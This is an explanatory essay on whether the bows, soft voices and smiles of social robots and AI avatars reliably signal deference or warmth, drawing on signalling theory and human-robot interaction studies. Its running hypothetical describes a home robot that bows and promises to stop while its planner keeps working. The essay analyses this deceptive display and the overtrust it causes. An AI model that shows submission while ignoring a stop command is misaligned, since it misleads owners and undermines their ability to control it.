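# Are the deference and warmth shown by robots and AI avatars honest signals?

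## What are deference, status and warmth signals, and how do machines produce them?

Social robots and AI avatars communicate through movement and tone of voice as well as words. They turn toward a speaker, nod, smile, bow, and raise or lower their voices. Engineers add these behaviours because many people find a machine easier to deal with when it moves and sounds a little like a person. People use one another's posture and tone to tell who is in charge, who will give way and who means well. Researchers in social robotics, human-computer interaction and the psychology of nonverbal communication study these signals.

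A *display* is any gaze, posture, movement, facial expression or tone that a person can read as social information. The definition depends on the person's interpretation because, as Urakami and Seaborn (2022) argue in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction*, it is questionable whether a robot intends anything by a gesture. They therefore count anything to which a person assigns meaning as a nonverbal cue, whether or not the sender meant it. By this definition, even the noise of the motors in a robot's arm can be a cue.

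A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as stopping on command. It does not imply feeling, since even a thermostat has a disposition to switch on the heating when the room cools. A machine's displays suggest that it has certain dispositions. *Deference* means giving way to another's wishes or judgement, and a deferential display suggests that the machine will do so. A *status signal* suggests rank relative to the other party, from dominant to submissive. *Warmth* is the impression that the other party means well, which is separate from the impression that it is competent.

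An AI system needs a body of some kind to produce such displays. An *embodied agent* has either a physical body (a robot) or a rendered one (an avatar). Humans usually control the avatars in games and online meetings, but the question of honest display concerns avatars controlled by software.

Suppose a home robot is clearing a kitchen table, and its owner, who still needs the papers on it, tells it to stop. The robot lowers its head, drops its gaze, and says softly that it will. Whether it stops depends on its planner, the software that selects its next action. The planner may cancel the task or send the arm out for the next sheet of paper. The lowered head and soft voice are the display, and the tendency to stop on command is the disposition. If the display occurs reliably more often when the robot is about to stop than when it is not, signalling theory calls it an honest signal.

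### How people show rank

Psychologists distinguish two ways of holding high rank, *dominance* and *prestige*. Dominant people use aggression and intimidation, and others defer to them out of fear. People with prestige show knowledge or skill, and others defer to them out of respect. Witkower, Tracy and colleagues (2020), in *Two Signals of Social Rank*, argued that the two should look different, because appearing threatening hurts a leader who depends on being liked, and appearing kind hurts one who depends on fear.

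Their first experiment is unusually relevant to avatars because it used a computer-generated man. They showed 121 people twelve versions of him. His posture was neutral or expansive, with hands on hips and chest exposed; he smiled slightly or did not; and his head was level or tilted ten degrees up or down. He always looked at the viewer. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated his prestige (how far others would seek his advice and admire him) and his dominance (how far he would use aggressive tactics to get his way). In the expansive posture, he averaged 5.00 for prestige when he smiled and raised his head, and 5.15 for dominance when he lowered his head and did not smile. Smiling had a much larger effect in lowering dominance ratings (partial eta squared = .32) than in raising prestige ratings (.04).

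So a lowered head can signal threat or submission, depending on where the eyes point. Witkower and colleagues note from earlier cross-cultural work that when the gaze drops along with the head, people read shame, submission and low status. A home robot whose eyes do not move within its head will look at the floor when it bows, and will tend to seem submissive. An avatar that makes the same neck movement while its software keeps its eyes fixed on the user's face will produce something close to the dominance display.

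These readings also occur outside North America. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* (Tracy and Witkower, 2026), a review of the research, reports that the Mayangna, a small-scale society in a remote part of Nicaragua, can tell the prestige display from the dominance display, and that North American children recognise the dominance display at two or three years old. It also reports exploratory analyses of people competing for rank, in which prestigious people pushed out their chests slightly, while dominant people spread their arms and took up space.

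Displays of low rank, by contrast, seem to serve largely to make the body small. *The evolution of shame and its display* (Landers and Sznycer, 2022) describes the typical display of shame as a slumped posture, a lowered head, averted eyes and less speech. Adults blind from birth produce it, so nobody needs to see it to learn it. It resembles the postures with which many animals, from macaques and dogs to lizards, submit in a contest. The usual explanation is that showing shame appeases an audience whose opinion of the person has just fallen, and so leads to milder treatment. *The origin of smiling, laughing, and crying* describes the cringe of a low-ranking person, with the shoulders up around the neck, the arms drawn in and the torso curved forward. The four studies in *Larger than Life* found that postures of high and low status change how big a person looks to others.

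Appeasing someone is different from promising to change. A child who hangs his head after a scolding accepts, for the moment, that he has lost standing, but he may misbehave in the same way tomorrow. The home robot's lowered head suggests that it ranks below its owner, but only its words commit it to stopping.

Bowing depends more on custom. *Embodied social exclusion*, a study of autobiographies by Dalits, the people at the bottom of the Indian caste order, draws on the sociologist Paul Connerton's point that a bow not only states submission but displays it in the body. One autobiography, Omprakash Valmiki's *Joothan*, describes a wedding custom of sending a Dalit groom to higher-caste houses to bow and beg for gifts. Valmiki saw the custom as a trap meant to keep his community subordinate. People in power can thus compel a bow from someone who rejects the ranking it displays, so a human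 bow has never reliably shown what the person bowing thought or would later do.

Gaze and distance also signal rank. *Power Moves Beyond Complementarity* (Weick, McCall and Blascovich, 2017) reviews evidence that people and many other animals treat a sustained stare as a threat. In one field experiment from the 1970s, drivers waiting at an intersection pulled away faster when a bystander stared at them. But a long direct look can also show interest, affection or love, and the person being looked at has to judge from context which is meant. Keeping a greater distance from someone signals respect.

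### Warmth, and what the voice adds

A smile is the most typical display of warmth. It is also part of the prestige display, so a machine can easily look both high-ranking and kind. Submission is separate from warmth, because someone who cringes looks harmless but gives no sign of caring about anyone else's interests.

Evidence is fairly clear on how a voice signals status, but not on how it signals warmth. *Nonverbal Behaviors "Speak" Relational Messages of Dominance, Trust, and Composure* gathers earlier findings that link loudness, low pitch and fast speech to perceived dominance. In *The role of valence, dominance, and pitch in perceptions of artificial intelligence*, Shiramizu, Lee and colleagues (2022) had about 500 English speakers rate 46 synthetic voices used in conversational software on 17 traits. The ratings fell along two main dimensions, valence and dominance. Valence was associated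 with trustworthiness, competence and sociability, and dominance with aggressiveness and masculinity. Lower voices sounded more dominant, and pitch alone accounted for 74 percent of the differences in dominance between voices. Pitch had no reliable relation to valence.

Shiramizu and colleagues then raised and lowered the pitch of each voice, to averages of about 185 and 142 hertz. Listeners rated the lower versions about half a point more dominant on a seven-point scale. Ratings of trustworthiness and competence did not reliably change.

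Studies of human voices have found different effects of pitch on trust. In *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*, listeners judged women's voices warmer at a higher pitch but more competent and trustworthy at a lower one, which suggests that warmth and trust should not be treated as one thing. A systematic review, *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, found that English-language studies mostly link higher pitch and rising intonation to trustworthiness, while studies in other languages disagree. For Spanish voices, *Forming social impressions from voices in native and foreign languages* reports that none of the vocal measures taken from the English research predicted judgements of trust or dominance. A designer who gives the home robot a higher, quieter voice can expect English speakers to hear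 it as less dominant, but it is much harder to predict whether they will also hear it as well-meaning.

### Why people read displays in machines

In a series of experiments in the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University found that people apply ordinary social rules to computers, even when they know they are dealing with computers. The finding became known as "computers are social actors". In one experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different computer or paper, much as people soften their criticism when the person concerned is in the room. Nass thought this came from habit. He believed that a few cues, such as speech or a familiar role, are enough to trigger a social routine, which people follow without considering whether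 it makes sense.

The ratings of synthetic voices fit that account, since Shiramizu and colleagues found the same two dimensions that earlier researchers had found for human faces and voices. But the habit may have limits. Weick and colleagues had 80 students in virtual reality walk around a figure to read a number on its back. The figure was either a man or a robot, and it either looked straight ahead or turned its head to keep staring at the student. Students who had just written about a time when they held power went about nine centimetres closer to the man when he stared than when he looked straight ahead. The other students tended to stay further away when he stared, but that difference was not statistically significant. With the robot, neither the stare nor the sense of power made a detectable difference. Weick and colleagues caution that something particular to their robot's appearance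 could explain this, so the experiment is weak evidence about robots in general, but it is a reason not to assume that every human rank signal works when a machine gives it.

Machines also have their own conventions. Urakami and Seaborn point out that on small commercial robots such as Nao, Cozmo and Vector, a raised head means the robot is active and a lowered head means it is inactive. The home robot's owner might therefore take the lowered head for submission or for the start of a shutdown. Either way, the owner would expect the same thing about the papers on the table.

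### How a machine produces a display

A set of numbers controls every display. In an avatar, the numbers set the angles of the body's joints and the strength of the face's *blendshapes*, each of which deforms the face in one way, such as raising the corners of the mouth. In a robot, they control motors, lights and a loudspeaker. Flobi, a research robot, "blushes" with red lights in its cheeks. The methods described below differ in what sets the numbers.

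The oldest method is hand-made animation. An animator poses the figure at a few moments, and software fills in the motion between them. The result is a stored clip in which, for example, the neck bends by a set angle over one second, holds, and comes back up. The animator fully controls how the movement looks, and the clip looks the same every time it plays.

The next method adds rules that attach clips to events. For example, a rule could make the home robot play the lowered-head clip and speak more quietly when its speech recogniser returns the word "stop". Researchers have built much more elaborate versions, and Urakami and Seaborn suggest that robot designers could adapt two of them. One is Lee and Marsella's behaviour generator, which times an agent's gestures to particular words in its speech. The other is the Behavior Markup Language, a notation that lets one program specify a nod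 or a glance and another carry it out.

*Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of such rules. It describes a virtual-reality counsellor built to practise *mimicry*, copying a person's expression, posture or head movement after a short delay. Earlier research had linked mimicry to liking and persuasion. The person wears a headset that tracks the face and head, and sits across a table from the avatar. The avatar then follows four rules.

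| What the person does | What triggers the rule | What the counsellor does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smiles | Average reading for the two lip corners above .05, stable for 30 frames | Smiles |
| Lowers the brow | No smile, and average brow reading above .20, stable for 30 frames | Lowers its brow |
| Tilts the head sideways | More than 10 degrees from the starting position | After one second, tilts to match as a mirror would, up to 30 degrees |
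| Slouches | Headset below a set height relative to its starting height, stable for 30 frames | Switches to a slouched resting animation |

The 30-frame requirement filters out twitches and the mouth movements of ordinary speech. With all delays included, the counsellor's copy began two to four seconds after the person's movement. None of the rules depends on what the person is talking about, so someone who smiled nervously while describing a bereavement would get a smile back.

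A different process produced the counsellor's words. A speech recogniser turned the person's speech into text, a language model (GPT-4o mini) wrote a short reply and a follow-up question, and a text-to-speech program read them aloud. Ordinary program code set how many follow-up questions were asked, when the topic changed and when the session ended, so that the language model could not alter the procedure.

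Because the words and the body ran separately, Gomez and colleagues could switch attuned language and mimicry on and off independently. Twenty people each had four short conversations, one for each combination of attuned or neutral words, with or without mimicry. For the attuned version, the researchers instructed the language model to acknowledge feelings, refer to details the person had given and offer light reassurance. For the neutral version, they instructed it to stay professional and keep to the task. The questions were moderately personal and came from a set that psychologists use to build closeness between strangers. After each conversation, the participant rated the counsellor on twelve traits, such as warm, caring and supportive, which together made up an empathy score.

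Attuned words raised that score from an average of 44.4 to 51.3, a statistically significant difference (p = .013). Mimicry raised it from 46.5 to 49.2, which could easily be chance (p = .273). Mimicry also made the counsellor seem more human, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = .052). One participant complained that a neutral version seemed to want "to solicit information to its benefit rather than my own". Both versions conducted the same interview for the same purpose, so this participant had inferred from the machine's choice of words whose interests it served.

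The experiment gives better evidence that the words had an effect than that mimicry had none. Twenty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from mimicry, and the counsellor had little to copy from some of them, who hardly smiled, tilted their heads or slouched. Among women, longer mimicry went with higher empathy ratings (r = .53), but that correlation comes from only 16 sessions with eight women, and Gomez and colleagues present it as exploratory. Length might also explain the effect of the words, because nobody matched the replies for length and the attuned ones may have been longer.

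### Language models that choose the gesture

A language model can choose gestures from a list to suit the situation, whereas rules have to anticipate every situation. Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, gave GPT-4o mini a description of an extroverted or introverted character, a situation, and a list of 29 actions. Thirteen were for the face ("avert gaze", "coy smile"), twelve for the body ("nod", "lean backward", "agree") and four for the voice (loud or small volume, fast or slow pace). For each turn, the model wrote a line of dialogue and picked actions to accompany it. Because it could not see the stock animation clips, another model had already described them in words. It described a wide gesture, for example, as the right hand moving in a large circle before both arms rise. A game engine then played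 the clips on a realistic male character, and a commercial text-to-speech service supplied the voice.

Han and colleagues had these characters talk to a second agent with no set personality. In one scenario a buyer wanted a refund and a seller wanted a bad review taken down; in the other, the two agents got acquainted. The extrovert smiled broadly, gestured widely and spoke loudly and fast, while the introvert averted its gaze, gestured narrowly and spoke quietly and slowly. Thirty people then watched videos of the conversations and rated the extroverted character as clearly more extroverted. Asked what had shaped their judgement, 60 percent named the words for the extrovert and 63 percent for the introvert, while 20 and 15 percent, respectively, named the body language. This agrees with the counsellor experiment, although people are not always good judges of what influenced them.

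The trait being portrayed was extraversion, and nobody asked the model for deference. But averted eyes and a quiet voice are also signs of submission, so a viewer could easily mistake this shy character for an obliging one. A designer who wanted an obliging character would need to change only a few sentences of the description. The "agree" action only animates a person agreeing, so if the buyer plays it during the dispute, the refund claim does not change.

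### Speech models and tone of voice

*Prosody* is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pace of speech. In the systems of Gomez and Han, the language model produced text, and a separate program then added prosody when it turned the text into sound. After a pilot study with 15 people, Han and colleagues controlled the tone with the four voice labels and by choosing a suitable voice for each character. Anyone who inspects such a system can find where it selected "small volume".

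Speech-to-speech models have no such point. They take in recorded speech and generate speech directly, producing the words and the tone together, typically by predicting a sequence of compact codes that a decoder converts into a sound wave. If the home robot used such a model, it might say "I'll stop" softly because people in its training recordings tended to speak softly when they gave way, or because its developers had rewarded a gentle manner. The system would not need a rule or label for softness. These models also respond faster, which is a large part of their appeal for conversation.

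### Deciding what to do and deciding how to look

In the home robot, the speech recogniser turns the word "stop" into text, and the engineers must choose where to send it. They may send it both to the expressive software, which lowers the head and softens the voice, and to the planner, which works out what to do about the table. The two work independently. The planner might carry on, for example, because the message got lost, because the robot is holding a glass that it has to put down first, or because its instructions give a tidy kitchen more weight than an interruption. The display looks the same in all these cases because it depends only on the word.

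The engineers could also connect the two so that the expressive software runs only after the planner has cancelled the task. The robot would then lower its head only if its arm was going to stop. An onlooker would see the same bow and hear the same sentence with either design.

A single large model may produce both a robot's words and its arm movements. That does not by itself link the robot's bowing to its stopping, because developers can train a model to sound obliging without training it to halt, or the reverse.

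There are practical reasons to keep gesture and planning separate. Animators and planning engineers have different skills, and many robots can use the same stock of gestures. The most important reason is speed, because people expect some reaction to a command almost at once, while a planner may need longer to find a safe way to stop the current action. The virtual counsellor took about a second and a half to begin a reply once it had the person's words, and participants in that study complained both of long pauses and of being cut off. A designer who wants the robot to seem attentive therefore has a reason to make it lower its head before the planner has produced a plan.

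## What makes a signal honest?

If a robot lowers its head before its planner has decided anything, people can't tell from the bow whether it will stop. Animals and people could mislead one another similarly. A weak animal would benefit from looking strong, and an incompetent worker from looking capable, yet rivals and employers still respond to these displays. Signalling theory, which economists and biologists began to develop in the 1970s, tries to explain why false displays stay rare enough that the true ones are worth responding to.

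### Signals and cues

Biologists distinguish a signal from a cue. A *signal* evolved because of its effect on others' behaviour, while a *cue* is any feature of the world that an observer can use as a guide, whatever produced it. For example, mosquitoes find people partly by the carbon dioxide they exhale, which is a cue and not a signal because exhaling it did not evolve to attract mosquitoes.

Cues can turn into signals. *Communication* (Wortham and Bryson, 2018), a survey for people who build lifelike machines, gives the example of an animal that leaves droppings at the edge of its territory because it is afraid there. Other animals come to associate the smell with the boundary, and the habit becomes a way of marking it. The first droppings are honest because the animal has no reason to leave them anywhere else, but once others respond to them, it has a reason to do so.

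The home robot's bow is a signal, at least in the loose sense that a designer added it for its effect on people. The whine of the arm's motors is a cue, and it gives an owner a better way than the bow to tell whether the arm has stopped.

### Costs that only some can afford

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence proposed that education could help employers identify able applicants when everyone claims to be able. As *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises it, the employer offers a high wage to people above some level of schooling and a low wage to the rest. If schooling is sufficiently harder for the less able, only the more able applicants will choose to get enough of it to earn the high wage. In this model, schooling can separate the two groups even if it teaches them nothing useful.

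Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi made a similar proposal about animals, now known as the *handicap principle*. Zahavi argued that peahens can trust a peacock's train because it makes survival harder, so only a fit male could carry it and live. Another standard example is the gazelle that leaps high on the spot when it sees a cheetah. Leaping uses time and energy that a slow gazelle would need to escape. Many biologists doubted Zahavi until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which a larger display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Most of the field took this as proof that honest signals have to be handicaps.

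Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that researchers misread Grafen's model. In the model, each male displays as much as is worthwhile for his condition, so he wastes nothing. Honesty follows from differences in how much display harms the males.

Some arithmetic shows why the difference matters more than the size of the cost. Suppose that being trusted is worth G to whoever displays, and that the display costs c1 to a party that will defer and c2 to one that will not. Each displays if the gain exceeds the cost, so only the deferential party displays when

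c1 < G < c2.

Suppose bowing brings either party a benefit, G, of 10. If the deferential party loses 4 by bowing and the other loses 15, the first gains 6 overall and the second would lose 5, so a bow reliably identifies the deferential party. If each loses 8, both still gain 2 overall, so both bow, and the bow doesn't show who is deferential despite the large loss to each.

The cost to an honest signaller can be zero or even negative, meaning that the signaller would benefit from the act even if nobody responded. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) gives a general solution for a large family of signalling models and finds that this cost has no bearing on whether honesty is stable. For honesty to be stable, departing from it has to be unprofitable. In the inequality above, this means that c2 must stay above G,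 however low c1 falls.

*Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) describes a second case, in which a signal is equally hard for everyone to send but some gain more from the response. A hungry chick gains more from a mouthful of food than a full one does, so a cry that takes both the same effort may be worthwhile only for the hungry one.

### Signals that are hard to fake

Some signals are honest because the body cannot fake them. Biologists call such a signal an *index*. The pitch of an animal's roar, for example, depends on the animal's size, so a small animal cannot roar as low as a large one. In the inequality, c2 is too high for the small animal to meet.

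The line between an index and a costly signal is blurred. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats the ease of faking as a matter of degree, with the leaping gazelle as an example. The leap takes energy, but it is also partly a direct demonstration of the speed and agility a gazelle needs to escape.

Machines have indices too, but a designer can remove them. The motor whines because it is turning, so the whine is good evidence of movement in a robot that nobody has tampered with. But *Towards a Typology of Meaningful Signals and Cues in Social Robotics* (Hegel, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2011) points out that sound designers at Porsche modify the sounds of its engines and switches to make the cars seem better. A robot maker could likewise muffle the arm or play a recording of it powering down.

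### Badges and punishment

Many animals signal rank with a patch of colour that takes little energy to grow. According to *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, more aggressive female paper wasps have more broken facial patterns. A timid wasp could look fierce just by having a different pattern. Experimenters have created such bluffers by repainting wasps' faces, but bluffers are rare in nature. The leading explanation is that other wasps challenge and punish them.

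*Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* shows the punishment directly, in an experiment that altered the dark stripe on the faces of a cooperative fish species. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as untouched controls, and fish with paled stripes received 1.5 times as much. The group therefore punished understatement as well as bluffing, though less severely.

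In *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias*, Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues (2018) pooled the evidence and cast doubt on the long-standing textbook example of a badge of rank, the house sparrow's plumage. The wasp and fish experiments better support the general mechanism, because the researchers changed the badge and observed the effects.

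A robot's bow is more like a badge than a roar, because any robot that can make the movement can bow, whether or not it will obey. Badges stay honest only where somebody tests them. A wasp that tests a rival risks injury, but a home robot's owner can easily test a bow by saying "stop" and checking whether the robot's arm stops. However, an owner who trusts the bow has less reason to check.

### Shared interest

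A signal that takes little effort to send can also be honest when both parties want the same outcome. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs, for example, have no reason to lie about which way they are about to turn.

The biologist John Maynard Smith used a model of begging chicks to describe the range between full agreement and open conflict. Sorbello, Tramonte and colleagues use a version of it in *An android architecture for bio-inspired honest signalling in Human-Humanoid Interaction* to introduce the theory to roboticists. A hungry chick dies unless its parent feeds it. A full chick survives without food with probability X. Any chick that gets food survives, apart from any risk from begging. Feeding lowers the parent's chance of survival by d, and because the two are related, each values the other's survival at a fraction r of its own.

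A full chick that begs for food raises its own chance of survival from X to 1, a gain of 1 − X. Feeding it lowers the parent's chance of survival by d, which counts as a loss of r × d to the chick, where r is their relatedness. With r = 0.5, X = 0.8 and d = 0.3, the chick gains 0.2 and loses 0.15, so it benefits from lying unless begging lowers its own chance of survival by more than 0.05, perhaps by attracting predators. If feeding is more dangerous for the parent, with d = 0.45, the chick's loss rises to 0.225. It then stays quiet even if begging carries no risk, while the parent still does better to feed a hungry chick than to let it die. The more the chick suffers from harming its parent, the less begging itself has to harm the chick for the signal to stay honest.

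Human language is the prime example of a low-effort signal between parties whose interests only partly agree. Wortham and Bryson attribute its honesty largely to reputation, and also to people's ability to check what they are told before acting on it. Many people lie, but those whose neighbours have caught them several times lose most of the benefit of speaking.

### Emotion as a sign of commitment

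The economist Robert Frank applied similar reasoning to feelings in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose two people want to open a restaurant together, and each will have chances to steal from the other undetected. Both would do better in an honest partnership than alone. But neither can believably promise not to steal, because a purely self-interested partner would do so once the business was running. Frank called this a *commitment problem*.

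Frank argued that emotions solve this problem. Someone who would feel wretched about stealing from a friend will leave the money alone even when nobody is looking. This disposition costs them some easy profits, so it benefits them only if potential partners can recognise it and choose them over others. Frank argued that partners can recognise it, though imperfectly, because emotion affects the body in ways that are hard to control. People cannot blush at will, and most cannot deliberately move certain facial muscles that move involuntarily in grief or fear. Similarly, a thief may avoid someone who visibly loses their temper over small wrongs, because that person might chase the thief at a cost far beyond the value of the goods.

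Frank concluded that a population would still settle at a mixture of honest people and cheats. If nearly everyone were trustworthy, people would stop scrutinising one another, and cheats would do well. As cheats became common, scrutiny would become worthwhile again. Later researchers looked for the gestures that predict selfish behaviour between strangers, and had a robot perform them.

On this account, a blush is informative because the emotion that reddens the face also makes cheating unpleasant. If the home robot's expressive software and its planner work independently, its displays and its actions have no such common cause. People can bow, but not blush, at will or under orders. In a robot this difference disappears, because the red lights in Flobi's cheeks are as easy to switch on as any other display.

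People seem to give less weight to an expression of feeling once they know that it took no effort. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that readers judge the senders of messages such as thanks and apologies to be less warm when a label states that AI helped to write them. Earlier work had found the same effect when readers merely suspected AI. The paper's explanation is that writing a message unaided shows that the sender felt strongly enough to write it, whereas someone who only knows that an apology is due could send an assisted one. This evidence concerns text from human senders, so it does not show that people respond the same way to a bow they can see.

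### The price of a false bow

For software, c1 and c2 are both close to zero. Playing the lowered-head clip uses a little electricity, and the same amount whatever the planner does next. Both kinds of robot therefore bow whenever G is above zero.

Hegel and colleagues are right that robot displays have other costs. They divide these into the cost of preparing a display (materials, hardware, software) and the cost of producing it during an interaction. Preparation can be expensive, but a company pays its animator the same whether or not the arm will stop. An honest display may even cost more than a dishonest one. A company that wants its robot to bow only when the task is cancelled must connect the expressive software to the planner, test the connection and accept a slower reaction. An unconditional bow is cheaper to build, so c1 may be higher than c2.

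If nature does not supply the cost of a false display, people can add one. Suppose that others catch a false display with probability p and then impose a fine F. A party that does not intend to defer expects to gain G and to pay pF, so it refrains when

pF > G.

With a gain of G = 10 and a detection probability of p = 0.2, the fine F must exceed 50. Halving the probability to 0.1 doubles the necessary fine to 100. This assumes that a party caught keeps its gain. If it also has to give back the 10, a fine above 40 is enough at p = 0.2.

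Losing repeat business can deter lying as a fine does. If a customer who catches a false bow would otherwise have come back n more times, and each return is worth 10, then F is 10n. If the chance of being caught, p, is 0.2, lying loses money on average when n is greater than 5. A company that sells each household one robot and never deals with it again has much less business to lose.

Heavy fines can deter honest displays as well as bluffs, because inspectors make mistakes. Suppose the home robot bows and its planner cancels the task, but the robot is holding a glass and takes four seconds to put it down. An inspector might count that honest bow as false. If inspectors wrongly penalise honest displays with probability q, an honest party goes on displaying only while qF is below G. With a fine of 60, q must be less than one in six.

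### How much a bow should change a person's mind

Bayes' rule can express the same reasoning from the observer's side, as a calculation of how much to revise a belief in light of evidence. The calculation is simplest with odds. The observer multiplies the odds before the evidence by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

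Suppose the home robot obeys 70 percent of commands to stop. Before it reacts to a command, the odds that it will stop are 7 to 3. If it bows at every command, a bow is equally likely whether or not the robot will stop. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the odds stay at 7 to 3 after a bow, and the owner should still put the chance of a stop at 70 percent.

But the owner has spent a lifetime among people, and may treat the bow as three times as likely from a robot that will comply as from one that won't. The odds of compliance then become 21 to 3, a probability of 0.875. Over 200 commands, the owner would expect the arm to carry on 25 times, but it would actually carry on 60 times. The gap between 0.875 and 0.7 is *overtrust*, which is trust that exceeds the system's reliability, while trust that matches it is *calibrated*.

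| | Robot that always bows | Robot whose bow depends partly on the planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bows when it is going to stop | 100% | 90% |
| Bows when it is not going to stop | 100% | 30% |
| Chance of stopping after a bow | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| Chance of stopping when there is no bow | (never happens) | 0.25 |

The right-hand column describes a robot that would justify the owner's interpretation. Both robots stop 70 percent of the time, so this one is no more obedient than the other. Its bow is still an honest signal, even though it is false in one of every eight cases, because honesty here depends on how well the display tracks the behaviour. Unlike the robot that always bows, this one sometimes fails to bow, which gives the owner a warning and a chance to take the papers off the table.

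### How roboticists have adapted the theory

Hegel and colleagues applied the distinction between signals and cues to robots. In their scheme, signals are things a designer adds to change what a user does, such as speech or a blinking light. Cues are everything else a user can learn from, whether or not the designer thought about it. The researchers classify both as human-like or artificial, and by the sense that detects them. They count a small body as a cue and note that roboticists often choose one to make a robot seem submissive. A designer chooses a robot's size, whereas an animal can't change its own, which is why size is good evidence about an animal.

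They also conclude that every human-like signal or cue in a robot is deceptive by definition, because a robot is not a human being. This is too broad to be of much use here. It puts a robot that bows only when it is going to stop in the same class as one that bows regardless, and the owner's papers depend on that difference. More helpfully, they argue that a user who catches one false signal may trust the robot's other signals less, and that other robots that send similar signals, including honest ones, may also lose credibility.

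In *Is honesty the best policy for mismatched partners?*, Huang and Moore (2022) start from *affordances*, the possibilities for action that an object's form suggests to a person. A robot with a fluent human voice seems capable of fluent human conversation, so people speak to it in ways it cannot follow. Huang and Moore propose that a robot's look, voice and behaviour should match its abilities, and cite the voice of MiRo, a small animal-like robot, as a success. They accept that some parts will match better than others, but suggest that signals that are correct on average can still reduce uncertainty.

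Their proposal concerns a robot's abilities and does not cover whether it will defer. A robot whose voice matched its modest grasp of language might still ignore the word "stop". They also define honest signals as ones that nobody can fake. A designer's choice of a modest voice does not meet that definition, because a less scrupulous designer could give the same voice to a machine it doesn't match.

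The term "honest signal" also has a second meaning, which adds to the difficulty. The computer scientist Alex Pentland used it for behaviour that people produce without thinking, such as mimicry and the energy they put into gestures. Huang and Moore draw on him as well as on biology, and so do Sorbello and colleagues, who built a system around Geminoid HI-1, a remote-controlled android made to look like its inventor, Hiroshi Ishiguro. In a pilot study with twelve people, cameras tracked those who sat facing the android, and the software was trained to recognise eleven actions, including touching the head and standing still. It makes sense to look for unguarded behaviour in the person in such a conversation, but the android has none. The virtual counsellor's copied smile would count as an honest signal under Pentland's label because it is mimicry, even though it was triggered when a reading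 for the lip corners crossed a threshold.

Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Communicative Robot Signals*, drop the distinction between signals and cues. They argue that it adds needless complexity for robots, because the same people design a robot's appearance and behaviour at about the same time. They instead describe each signal by five properties, which apply to the home robot as follows.

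| Property | Possible values | The home robot's bow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Biological, artificial or a hybrid | Biological, since designers copied it from people |
| Deliberateness | Intentional, or a by-product of some other action | Intentional |
| Reference | To the outside world, or to the robot's own state | To the robot's own state |
| Genuineness | Honest or deceptive | Depends on what the robot has decided |
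| Clarity | Explicit or implicit | Implicit, as the owner might take it for a shutdown |

Holthaus and colleagues judge whether a signal is genuine by the information the robot has. If a receptionist robot points a visitor down the wrong corridor because its map is faulty, its signal is still honest. This is similar to the everyday difference between a lie and a mistake. Under the statistical definition, however, a display that is often wrong is a poor signal whatever the reason. The statistical definition is more useful to the owner of the papers, but the robot's information matters more when deciding whom to blame.

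The rule is hard to apply when information sits in different parts of a machine. If the planner has already set the robot to carry on, the robot as a whole has the information that makes its bow false, even though the expressive software has received only the word "stop". If the planner has not yet selected an action, that information isn't anywhere in the robot, and it is unclear how the rule applies.

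Holthaus and colleagues call a display of emotion dishonest because it implies that the robot can feel. But they make a different judgment about Cozmo, a toy robot that offers people its front loader for a fist bump and reacts when the bump does not come in time. They count this gesture as honest because the programmers had modelled a "desire" for the fist bump. By that reasoning, engineers could make the home robot's bow honest by adding a variable called "deference" that triggers it, even if the variable had no effect on the arm. A better test for this purpose is whether the state that produces the display also affects the robot's other behaviour. Whether simulated feeling is deceptive in itself is a separate question, on which philosophers disagree.

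### Where the comparison with animals fails

When a false signal spreads among animals, receivers that fall for it lose out, and over many generations the species comes to ignore it. Robot signals did not evolve in this way. Designers copied the robot's bow from humans, who already respond to bows. The closest natural equivalent is mimicry, as when a harmless butterfly has the colours of a poisonous one. Predators avoid the harmless butterfly because poisonous ones have made them sick, so it is protected by a warning to which it contributes nothing.

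In *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, Donath (2018) argues against taking robots at face value. Her central point is that a person's calm manner and direct gaze are reasonably good evidence of trustworthiness because they are connected to underlying thoughts and feelings, and a designer who copies them into a machine does not copy that connection. A robot that asks about someone's feelings as part of a therapy program may look and sound exactly like one that is gathering material for advertisers. Her argument shows that a machine's display is not credible merely because the same display is credible in a person. It leaves open whether engineers could build a new connection into the machine.

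Donath also asks who benefits. AIBO, the robot dog that Sony introduced in 1999, was built to make people fond of it and had, in her view, no further purpose. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa also sells things for Amazon, and Donath writes that while AIBO had owners, "Alexa has customers". A real dog that begs with big eyes gets the treat itself, but when a robot's soft voice wins trust, the gain G goes to its maker or to whoever is paying the maker. Wortham and Bryson suggest that when different parties own parts of a system and have their own goals, roboticists may do better to think of communication as coercion than as cooperation.

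The penalty therefore also has to reach the company, because the home robot's planner will choose the same action after a fine unless somebody changes the planner. The company gains from false bows by every robot it sells. If these bows are worth 10 for each of 100,000 robots, the company gains a million. With a one-in-five chance of detection for the whole product line, the fine would have to exceed five million.

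Sincerity inside the company does not make a signal honest either. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* observes that the people who announce an AI developer's ethical principles may mean every word, and the announcement may still be useless for predicting what the company will do. Likewise, an animator may give a robot a humble bow because she believes it will obey, while another team designs it to put tidying the kitchen ahead of responding to interruptions.

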